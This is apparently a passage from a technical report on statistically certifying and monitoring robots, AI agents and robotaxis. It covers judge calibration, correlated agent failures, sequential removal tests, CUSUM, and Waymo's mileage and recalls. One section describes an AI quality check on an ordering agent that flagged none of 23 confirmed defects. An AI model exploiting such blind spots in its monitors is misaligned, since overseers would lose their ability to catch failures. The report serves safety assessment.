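*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a way to shorten it by choosing which results to label. As *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out, the formula makes sense only if the judge flags real failures more often than it flags passes. With a weak judge, s − f is small, and dividing by it magnifies every error in the estimates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability and notes that reusing one calibration for several models assumes that the judge treats them all alike. An operator who updates an agent should therefore recheck the judge.

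*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent's automatic quality check flagged none of 100 test conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. With the running settings, an operator who relied on that check would have certified the agent after 56 conversations. The operator could not have corrected the check's results, because s and f are both zero for a check that never flags anything, and the formula then divides by zero.

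The AI judge behind the check wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. But the developers had set the check to count only crashes, missing replies and violations of a few fixed rules, so it ignored the notes. An operator can catch this kind of fault with little effort by running a few dozen known failures through the whole scoring system before screening starts. Zhang and colleagues counted defects rather than failed conversations, so the agent's true failure rate is unknown. Human reviewers also make mistakes. In another batch, a second round of review confirmed only 85 of 147 suspected problems.

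### Units that fail together

Robots that run the same software can all fail for the same reason. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often this happens to AI agents across 18,000 experimental missions. In each mission, two agents worked one after the other on a retail or financial task, and fixed code scored them both. In 6,000 of the missions, both agents ran the same model. One agent failed 39 percent of these missions and the other failed 37 percent. Both failed in 36 percent, compared with about 15 percent if their failures had been independent. Of the 2,418 missions in which at least one agent failed, both failed in 2,177, or 90 percent.

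The second agent received the first one's output, so some mistakes may have passed from one to the other. That cannot explain all the shared failures, because in a smaller experiment, copies of one model worked separately on the same missions and still failed together in 83 to 85 percent of the missions where either failed. Sharing a mission probably matters too, since some missions are hard for any agent. When the second agent ran a different model, the share was still 74 percent for a model from the same company and 79 percent for one from another company. Delivery robots each have their own deliveries, so their failures should overlap less, except when a storm or a faulty update affects them all.

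The limit on wrongful removal still holds under this kind of dependence, because the operator judges each robot on its own record. The fleet-wide averages that Castellano and colleagues prove also hold, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages whether or not the parts are related. At least 90 percent of protected robots therefore still stay in service on average, and the bound on average exposure (after the correction for overshoot) still applies. Family-wise control also remains valid.

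However, the operator can no longer expect the actual result to be close to the average. For example, in a fleet of 250 robots with a failure rate of 0.05, the operator wrongly removes about 20 on average. If their results are independent, the number is usually between 11 and 28. If a shared fault makes all 250 pass and fail together, the operator has a 92 percent chance of losing none and an 8 percent chance of losing them all. Similarly, if 100 unsafe robots had identical records, one unlucky streak of passes would certify all 100 for busy streets.

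Some fleet-wide methods can lose their proofs altogether, including the LOND and LORD rules and repeated e-BH checks.

Daily failure totals can reveal a shared cause. The fleet makes about 8,200 deliveries a day, and about 820 of them fail at an average failure rate of 0.10. If the deliveries were independent, this total would typically vary by about 27 from day to day, so a day with 1,000 failures suggests that something affected many robots at once. When the test flags many robots for removal in the same week, the operator should take them off the street but look for a common fault before replacing them.

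### Failures that come in runs

Dependence within one robot's record is more dangerous, because it can push the chance of wrongful removal above its limit. Imagine a robot whose failures always come four in a row, perhaps because its camera fogs up and takes an hour to clear. It averages 76 passes between these runs of failures, so its long-run failure rate is 0.05. Four straight failures add 2.77 to its score, which is enough for removal unless earlier passes have lowered the score enough to prevent it. The operator has about a 43 percent chance of eventually removing this robot, well above the 10 percent limit.

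The guarantee fails because the robot's chance of failing depends on its last result. Let p_t be the chance that a robot fails its next trial, given everything that has happened so far. That trial multiplies the likelihood ratio on average by

p_t × µ/(µ − ε) + (1 − p_t) × (1 − µ)/(1 − µ + ε).

As long as p_t never exceeds µ − ε, this average is at most 1, so Ville's inequality still limits wrongful removals to α. The trials do not have to be independent, and the failure rate can change, for example from 1 percent of a robot's deliveries one day to 5 percent the next. But once the camera has fogged up, the chance of failing the next delivery is 100 percent, far above the permitted 5 percent.

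Bhardwaj and colleagues, whose certificates rest on a similar condition, show how to check a record for runs. They calculated how strongly each agent's result was related to its results up to ten missions earlier, then used this to calculate the design effect, the factor by which dependence increases the variance of the failure count. The largest design effect they found was 1.15, which would make confidence intervals about 7 percent too narrow. The design effect for the robot with the foggy camera would be nearly 4.

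If failures come in runs, the operator can stop a robot after its first failure until the cause is gone, and count only that failure. This is legitimate only if the robot makes no deliveries in the meantime. Otherwise the record would leave out failures that customers or pedestrians experienced.

### Units that get harder work

A robot can look unsafe only because the dispatcher sends it on hard routes. Suppose three-quarters of the fleet's deliveries are on easy routes and one-quarter are on hard ones. A robot at the edge of protection fails 3 percent of easy deliveries and 11 percent of hard ones, for an average of 5 percent. A robot at the requirement fails twice as often on each type of route, at 6 and 22 percent, for an average of 10 percent.

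If the first robot gets only hard routes, its failure rate is 0.11, and the operator removes it after 82 to 107 deliveries on average. If the second gets only easy routes, its failure rate is 0.06, and it has at least a 70 percent chance of staying in service forever. To spot uneven route assignments like these, the operator can tabulate each robot's share of hard routes and the fleet's failure rate on each type of route.

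The simplest remedy is to draw each robot's next route at random from the usual mix. Before each draw, the first robot's chance of failing is 5 percent, so the guarantee holds. Keeping the robot in the hills for a whole month would break the guarantee.

When random assignment is impractical, the operator can adjust the score for difficulty by comparing the rates that apply to each type of route:

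| Route | Rates compared | A failure adds | A pass subtracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.06 against 0.03 | 0.693 | 0.031 |
| Hard | 0.22 against 0.11 | 0.693 | 0.132 |

A pass on a hard route now counts about four times as much in the robot's favor as a pass on an easy one. For a robot with rates of 0.03 and 0.11, the average multiplier of the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 on both kinds of route, so the limit on wrongful removal holds however the dispatcher assigns routes, as long as the dispatcher does not know the result in advance. Hard routes are also about four times as informative for a robot at the requirement, so an operator with a limited budget for staged trials could use mostly hard ones.

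The adjustment depends on knowing how hard each route is. If the operator estimates this from the fleet's own failures and the worst robots happen to work in the hills, the hills will look harder than they are, and the adjustment will allow bad robots too many failures. Assigning some deliveries at random avoids this. The adjustment protects only robots that meet the limit on both types of route. A robot with poor traction might fail 1 percent of easy deliveries and 16 percent of hard ones, for an average below 5 percent, and still lose its protection if it mostly works in the hills.

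### How a good record hides a decline

Parts wear out, developers update software, and robots move to new districts. An open-ended test is slow to detect these changes because each pass lowers the score, which has no lower limit.

After 500 deliveries at a failure rate of 0.05, a robot has about 25 failures and 475 passes. Its score is 25 × 0.693 − 475 × 0.054, or about −8.4. If a bearing then wears out and the failure rate jumps to 0.20, the score must rise by 10.7 to reach the removal threshold. That takes 112 to 119 deliveries on average, compared with 24 to 31 for a new robot with the same fault. If the rate rises only to 0.10, removal takes more than 500 deliveries.

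The longer a robot's good record, the longer it takes to remove the robot after it declines, so the most trusted robots can do the most harm. After a year of 3,000 deliveries at a failure rate of 0.05, a robot's score is about −50. If it then starts to fail one delivery in five, the operator needs about 550 more deliveries to remove it.

A test result applies only while the unit behaves much as it did during testing, and new surroundings can raise the failure rate without any change in the unit. Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's sensitivity by running the same tasks normally and then with tool faults, altered interfaces or reworded instructions. They divide the success rate under each change by the normal success rate. If an agent normally succeeds 95 percent of the time, a ratio of 0.95 means that it succeeds only about 90 percent of the time under the change, so its failure rate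 nearly doubles.

### Restarting the record

One remedy is to reset every score to zero periodically, for example every 500 deliveries, but each reset exposes a good robot to another risk of wrongful removal. If each period used the full tolerance of 0.10, a robot with a failure rate of 0.05 would have nearly a 40 percent chance of removal within a year. Dividing the tolerance among the year's six periods brings the total back to 0.10 but raises the bound on the average number of trials from 145 to 232.

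A reset also throws away evidence that is building up against a bad robot. Staggered restarts avoid this. The operator starts a new record every 100 deliveries, keeps the old ones running, and removes the robot when any record reaches its threshold. If the i-th record has a tolerance of 0.10/(i(i + 1)), the tolerances add up to at most 0.10 over the robot's life. After a year, the removal threshold for a new record is a score of about 9.2. If the robot's failure rate then jumps to 0.20, a new record starts within 100 deliveries and reaches its threshold after at most about 104 more on average. Removal therefore takes about 200 deliveries in total, compared with 550 using a single year-old record.

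### Cumulative sums

In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which in effect starts a new record at every trial. The operator updates a robot's score as usual but never lets it fall below zero. A robot that has worked well for years therefore has almost the same score as a new one, so a decline shows up as quickly as it would in a new robot.

The price is that every robot eventually causes a false alarm, however good it is, unless it never fails. The operator can only choose how rarely this happens:

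| Alarm threshold | Average deliveries between false alarms at a failure rate of 0.05 | Average deliveries to detect a jump to 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| ln 10 = 2.30 | 560 | at most 31 |
| ln 100 = 4.61 | 7,400 | at most 56 |
| ln 1,000 = 6.91 | 77,000 | at most 80 |

With the usual removal threshold of 2.30, a good robot would cause about five false alarms a year. With the highest threshold in the table, it would cause one about every 26 years, so 250 such robots would cause about ten a year. Even with that threshold, the operator detects the worn bearing sooner than with the ordinary test after 500 good deliveries.

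An operator can use the open-ended test to remove robots that were unsafe from the start, and a CUSUM with a high threshold to detect later decline. Only the open-ended test has a lifetime limit on wrongful removal, so it makes sense to treat a CUSUM alarm as a reason to inspect and retest the robot rather than to scrap it.

### When a certificate expires

In *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026) test whether a robot can safely keep a smaller safety margin in its control calculations. The robot's own actions affect its later results, so their test relies only on the chance of a bad outcome given the past. A certificate shows only that the risk was below the limit at some earlier time, so before relying on it for future control, they add a buffer for how much the risk might have risen since.

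A fleet operator can do the same. If a robot's failure rate might rise by 0.02 before its next check, the operator can certify it against a limit of 0.08 instead of 0.10. A robot that never fails then needs 94 straight passes to be certified instead of 56. The operator has to judge how large the buffer should be from wear and working conditions, and past trials cannot prove that it is large enough.

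Bhardwaj and colleagues limit each certificate to the mix of tasks, the model versions and the arrangement of agents in the test, and it lapses when any of these changes. For a physical robot, the operator should also set an expiry date and renew the certificate using only trials run since the last certificate was issued. Otherwise a worn robot could be renewed because of trials it passed before it wore down.

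### When a unit needs a new record

A repair or recalibration that could affect a unit's chance of failing calls for a new record, as does any change of configuration. A new battery of the same type or a coat of paint would not normally require one. In doubtful cases, the operator can keep a positive score and reset a negative one to zero. Keeping the positive score stops a bad robot from escaping removal through frequent minor repairs, and resetting the negative one prevents an old good record from hiding damage done by the repair. This policy also makes wrongful removals somewhat more likely.

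*Physical AI* recommends testing a revised control policy in new physical trials that cover the conditions that caused the failures, the tasks the old policy did well, and a representative range of ordinary work. Developers must keep these trials separate from the ones they used to make the revision. The monograph also warns that retraining may be the wrong fix. If a camera mount is loose, retraining the policy on the resulting failures may teach it to compensate for a machine that is still getting worse.

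An update should first go to a small group of robots that covers the fleet's range of hardware and tasks, while others stay on the old version for comparison. If failures rise, the operator stops the rollout and restores the earlier configuration. Even then, *Physical AI* calls for a calibration check and a physical acceptance test before each robot returns to service, because restoring the old software does not repair physical damage.

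A robot that the operator removed for failing too often should pass a certification test in a test yard before it rejoins the fleet, since the repair may not have worked. If each attempt allows a 0.05 chance of false certification, a robot whose repair failed could have a 40 percent chance of passing by luck within ten attempts. The operator can keep the total chance within 0.05 by allowing 0.025 on the first attempt and halving the allowance on each later one. A robot that never fails during testing then needs 69 straight passes on the first attempt, 82 on the second and about 13 more on each later one. The operator must count attempts by serial number, because the total chance can exceed 0.05 if the count restarts after each repair.

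## Screening when the allowed failure rate is very small

A repaired robot can be recertified in 69 deliveries only because the requirement allows one failure in ten. For failures that injure people, the limit might be one in 10,000 or one in a million, and the same tests would then need more trials than one robot will make in its working life.

### The same number of failures, spread over more trials

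Suppose the operator keeps the slack at half the requirement, as in the running example. A failure then adds ln 2, or 0.693, to the evidence score however strict the requirement is, but a pass subtracts only about µ/2. For a unit exactly at a small requirement, the average evidence per trial is

kl(µ, µ/2) ≈ µ(ln 2 − 1/2) = 0.193µ.

The number of trials before removal therefore grows in proportion to 1/µ. With a false-removal tolerance of 0.05, the score has to reach ln 20, or 3.00, and the last failure can take it up to 0.693 higher. The average is then between about 15.5/µ and 19.1/µ trials:

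| Requirement | Average deliveries before removal | Time at 3,000 deliveries a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 145 to 179 | about three weeks |
| 1 in 100 | 1,540 to 1,900 | six to eight months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 15,500 to 19,100 | five to six years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 155,000 to 191,000 | 52 to 64 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 15.5 to 19.1 million | over 5,000 years |

In every row, the robot fails roughly 15 to 19 times before the operator removes it. If each failure injures someone, the test would be unacceptable even if the operator could wait that long.

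Much worse robots are removed sooner, but still slowly. If the requirement is one failure in 10,000 deliveries, a robot that fails once in 1,000 lasts 5,000 to 5,700 deliveries, or nearly two years, and fails at least five times. Even under the first-failure rule, a robot exactly at the requirement would work for more than three years on average before it was removed. Certification would also be slow, because a zero-failure demonstration would take about 30,000 successful deliveries in a row, or ten years.

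### Driving as a test case

Fatal crashes are a well-studied example of a very rare failure. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the zero-failure formula, autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the same rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet, because the estimate needs about 96 deaths.

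Google's test fleet had 55 vehicles at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles. Its successor is Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026, and the total on its safety page had reached 271.3 million by the end of June. At more than 4 million miles a week, Waymo would have passed 275 million within days.

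That milestone is weaker evidence than it seems, because the RAND figure assumes no deaths. Waymo counts fatal and serious-injury crashes together. It reports 55 fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95 percent reduction, which implies about three crashes instead of the expected 58. If none of the three was fatal, the 95 percent upper limit on the fatal crash rate is 1.10 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate. If one was fatal, Waymo needs about 435 million miles to support the same claim, and if all three were, about 711 million.

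The evidence on less extreme outcomes is much stronger. The next table shows how far a fleet would have to drive without such an event to demonstrate a rate below the human one. Waymo's roughly 3,800 vehicles each drive an average of about 55,000 miles a year, based on the fleet's weekly mileage.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Event-free miles needed | One vehicle | Whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
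| Death | 0.011 | 275 million | 5,000 years | 16 months |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 260 years | under 4 weeks |
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 14 years | 1.4 days |

The first rate is the national one from 2013, and the other two are Waymo's estimates for the areas where it operates. Waymo had three serious crashes in 271 million miles, so its rate is almost certainly below 0.21 per million. The comparison covers surface streets, not freeways. Waymo doesn't count a crash as serious until it obtains the police report, so the true count could be somewhat higher. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

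Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive enough test miles to prove self-driving cars safe before releasing them. Waymo's record is consistent with this conclusion because its cars drove most of their miles after release, while carrying passengers.

### Pooling the miles of identical units

A single vehicle contributes little to a record of 271 million miles, but units that run the same software can share one record. A fleet of 1,000 delivery robots makes about 8,200 deliveries a day, so a shared program that fails exactly once in 10,000 deliveries reaches the removal threshold after about three weeks, instead of the 52 to 64 years it would take with one robot. This assumes that the robots are identical and that one event does not make many of them fail at once.

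A pooled record can hide a single defective machine. Suppose the requirement is at most one failure in 10,000 deliveries. Of the 1,000 robots, 999 fail once in 20,000 deliveries, and one with a damaged sensor fails once in 100. In a year, the good robots have about 150 failures in total and the damaged one has 30. The pooled rate is 180 failures in 3 million deliveries, or one in about 16,700, which meets the requirement. The pooled evidence score is about −25, well below the −3.00 threshold, so the fleet qualifies for a certificate even though one robot fails at 100 times the permitted rate and causes a sixth of all the failures.

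The operator can identify the damaged robot quickly from its own record. Five failures within about 9,400 deliveries are enough to remove a robot, and this one reaches its fifth failure after an average of 500 deliveries, which takes two months. The operator should therefore keep a pooled record for each software version and a separate record for each robot.

A moderately bad robot can go undetected by both the test on its own record and the test on the pooled rate. A robot that fails once in 2,000 deliveries, five times the permitted rate, has only one or two failures a year. Its own record takes more than three years to reach the threshold, and its failures barely change the pooled rate. To find such a robot, the operator has to inspect it or count events that happen more often than failures.

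Software updates also limit pooling, since each version needs its own record. One Waymo release reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025, and its replacement was fully in place by mid-November. At the 2 million miles a week that NHTSA reported that autumn, cars running the release drove roughly 16 million miles. Even if there were no deaths over that distance, the upper limit on the death rate would be about 19 per 100 million miles, 17 times the human rate. Waymo's total of 271 million miles covers several versions, and applying it to the newest one assumes that updates have not made the driving worse.

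### Giving credit for earlier assurance

Engineers usually know something about a system before it goes on the road, from design reviews, verified backup systems and earlier tests. Conservative Bayesian inference uses this knowledge and, like Salako and Muhammad's method, needs only a few stated beliefs and assumes the worst case that fits them. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) ask the assessor for a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and for the lowest failure rate that is physically possible.

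After n miles without a death, the least favorable case is that the true rate is either exactly ε, with probability θ, or barely above the limit p that the assessor wants to rule out. Driving n miles without a death multiplies the odds in favor of ε by about e^((p − ε)n). For 95 percent confidence those odds have to reach 19 to 1, so

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues set p to the human fatality rate and ε to a rate 100 times lower. An assessor who is already 90 percent sure that the car meets the lower rate needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the RAND figure, while one who is 10 percent sure needs 476 million. The two methods give the same figure when the assessor is about 50 percent sure.

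Fewer miles are needed because of the initial belief, which the miles do little to test. At θ = 0.95, the formula gives a required mileage of zero. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on how often similar systems with similar verification turned out to be free of safety faults. Learned driving software has a short history of this kind, and they are more hopeful about simple backup systems that engineers can verify by conventional means.

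If one death occurs, the same method gives about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million. The stated beliefs allow for a fatality rate as low as one in 10¹⁵ miles, and a death is almost impossible for a car that safe. In the least favorable case, all of the assessor's confidence in the car came from the possibility that it was that safe, so the death removes nearly all of that confidence.

Zhao and colleagues also apply the method to a new software version. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99 percent sure, it needs 19 million, which Waymo's fleet now drives in less than five weeks. At 80 percent, it needs 170 million, far more than any version is likely to drive before the next update. The same figures apply to moving an unchanged car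 to a new city.

### Simulating rare situations

Simulation reduces the number of trials needed by skipping the uneventful ones. Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars in front of a delivery robot once in 10,000 deliveries. If the robot passes 300 simulated versions of this event, the operator can be 95 percent confident that it would fail in fewer than one in 100 such events. Multiplying the two rates gives less than one such failure per million deliveries. Showing this on the street with the same confidence would take about 3 million deliveries without a failure.

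The calculation needs an accurate figure for how often the event happens. If children run out once in 2,000 deliveries rather than once in 10,000, the risk is five times the calculated figure. The calculation also assumes that the simulated child, street and brakes behave like real ones, and running more simulations cannot correct an error in any of them. Finally, it covers only the situations that someone thought to simulate, so it leaves out whatever other situations add to the total risk.

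Zhao and colleagues treat failure-free simulation as one reason to raise θ, depending on how much the assessor trusts the simulator. This is more cautious than adding simulated miles to real ones. By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven 20 million on the road, so if the two had been added together, the real miles would barely have affected the total.

### Counting near misses

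Near misses are much more common than injuries, so the operator can finish a test sooner by counting them. With the earlier figures of one injury per million deliveries and one injury per 1,000 near misses, the allowed rate is one near miss per 1,000 deliveries. Testing the shared software against that rate takes about two days across the fleet, compared with five or six years if the operator counts injuries.

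The method assumes that the ratio of near misses to injuries is known and stays the same. An update could halve the number of near misses while making each one three times as likely to injure someone. Injuries would then rise by half, although the near-miss record would show an improvement.

Waymo's figures suggest that such ratios differ between drivers. Its cars have had about 180 crashes with any reported injury and about three with a serious one, or one in 60, though three crashes are too few to estimate this ratio precisely. Among human drivers in the same areas, the ratio is about one in 18. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's 180 crashes gives about ten serious ones. That overestimates Waymo's serious crashes, but the same method could underestimate them for another system.

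Disengagements, in which a human test driver takes over from the car, are another possible substitute. Zhao and colleagues argue that forecasts of disengagement trends are useful for planning but unsuitable for safety claims.

Near misses are better for raising an alarm than for certifying safety. A sudden increase is a good reason to investigate even if nobody knows the exact ratio of near misses to injuries, but a low count is weak evidence about injuries unless that ratio holds.

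### Releasing an update in stages

A staged release limits the harm a bad update can do while the operator gathers evidence. Suppose the operator installs new software on 10 robots for a week, then on 100, then on all 1,000. The first 10 robots make about 580 deliveries in their week. If the update causes an average of at least one failure per 190 deliveries, the operator has at least a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure that week. At a rate of one in 190, the 10 robots would fail about three times that week, while a full release would cause more than 40 failures a day.

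Each larger stage can reveal faults about a tenth as common as the previous stage could, down to one in 1,900 deliveries in the second week and one in 19,000 in the third. The small early stages therefore catch frequent faults but miss rarer ones. They can miss even a serious fault if it appears only in situations the first few robots rarely encounter.

### What robotaxi recalls withdrew

Waymo owns its fleet and can change the software or the permitted roads remotely, without bringing cars back to a workshop. In each of four recent recalls, it changed one or both for every affected driverless vehicle rather than singling out a defective car.

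| Recall | Events listed | Vehicles | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | at least 13 | 3,067 | Software update |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 1 | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive |
| Freeway construction, July 2026 | 13 | 3,871 | Freeway limits, then software update |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 11 | 4,488 | No freeway trips |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) defines the school-bus defect by software version. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. The software in some Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus then determined that they were blocking it, and the cars drove on while its lights were still flashing. The first known event was on September 22, after the release had reached most of the fleet, so the earlier stages of the rollout had not exposed the fault.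 Police issued 12 citations, and there were no collisions. Waymo decided on a fix on October 30 and installed it in stages between November 5 and 17, before it formally decided on a recall.

One event led to Waymo's flooded-road recall. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty car detected deep water on a 40-mile-per-hour road on April 20, slowed down and drove into it. The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and places with a high risk of such floods. This is the first-failure rule applied to shared software. Applying it to all driving would have taken 3,791 vehicles off the road, but Waymo limited it to the dangerous conditions, which made it practical to act on one event.

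The 13 freeway events are weaker statistical evidence than 13 independent failures would be. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one on April 11, five in construction zones around Phoenix on April 19, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18. Cars with the same software probably met the same few road layouts and made the same mistake, so the events prove that the software had a fault but don't reliably show how often it fails.

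Waymo updated the software in June and began resuming freeway driving on June 25. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three on November 9. Again, none involved collisions or injuries. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo withdrew freeway trips nationwide. At the end of November, Waymo still had no permanent fix.

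The school-bus repair is also in doubt. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update worked, because most of the known violations happened after Waymo had installed it. Encounters with stopped school buses are a better measure of the repair than miles, since a car can drive all summer without meeting a school bus. To be 95 percent confident that the repaired software wrongly drives past fewer than one stopped bus in 10,000, the operator would need about 30,000 encounters after the update without a violation.
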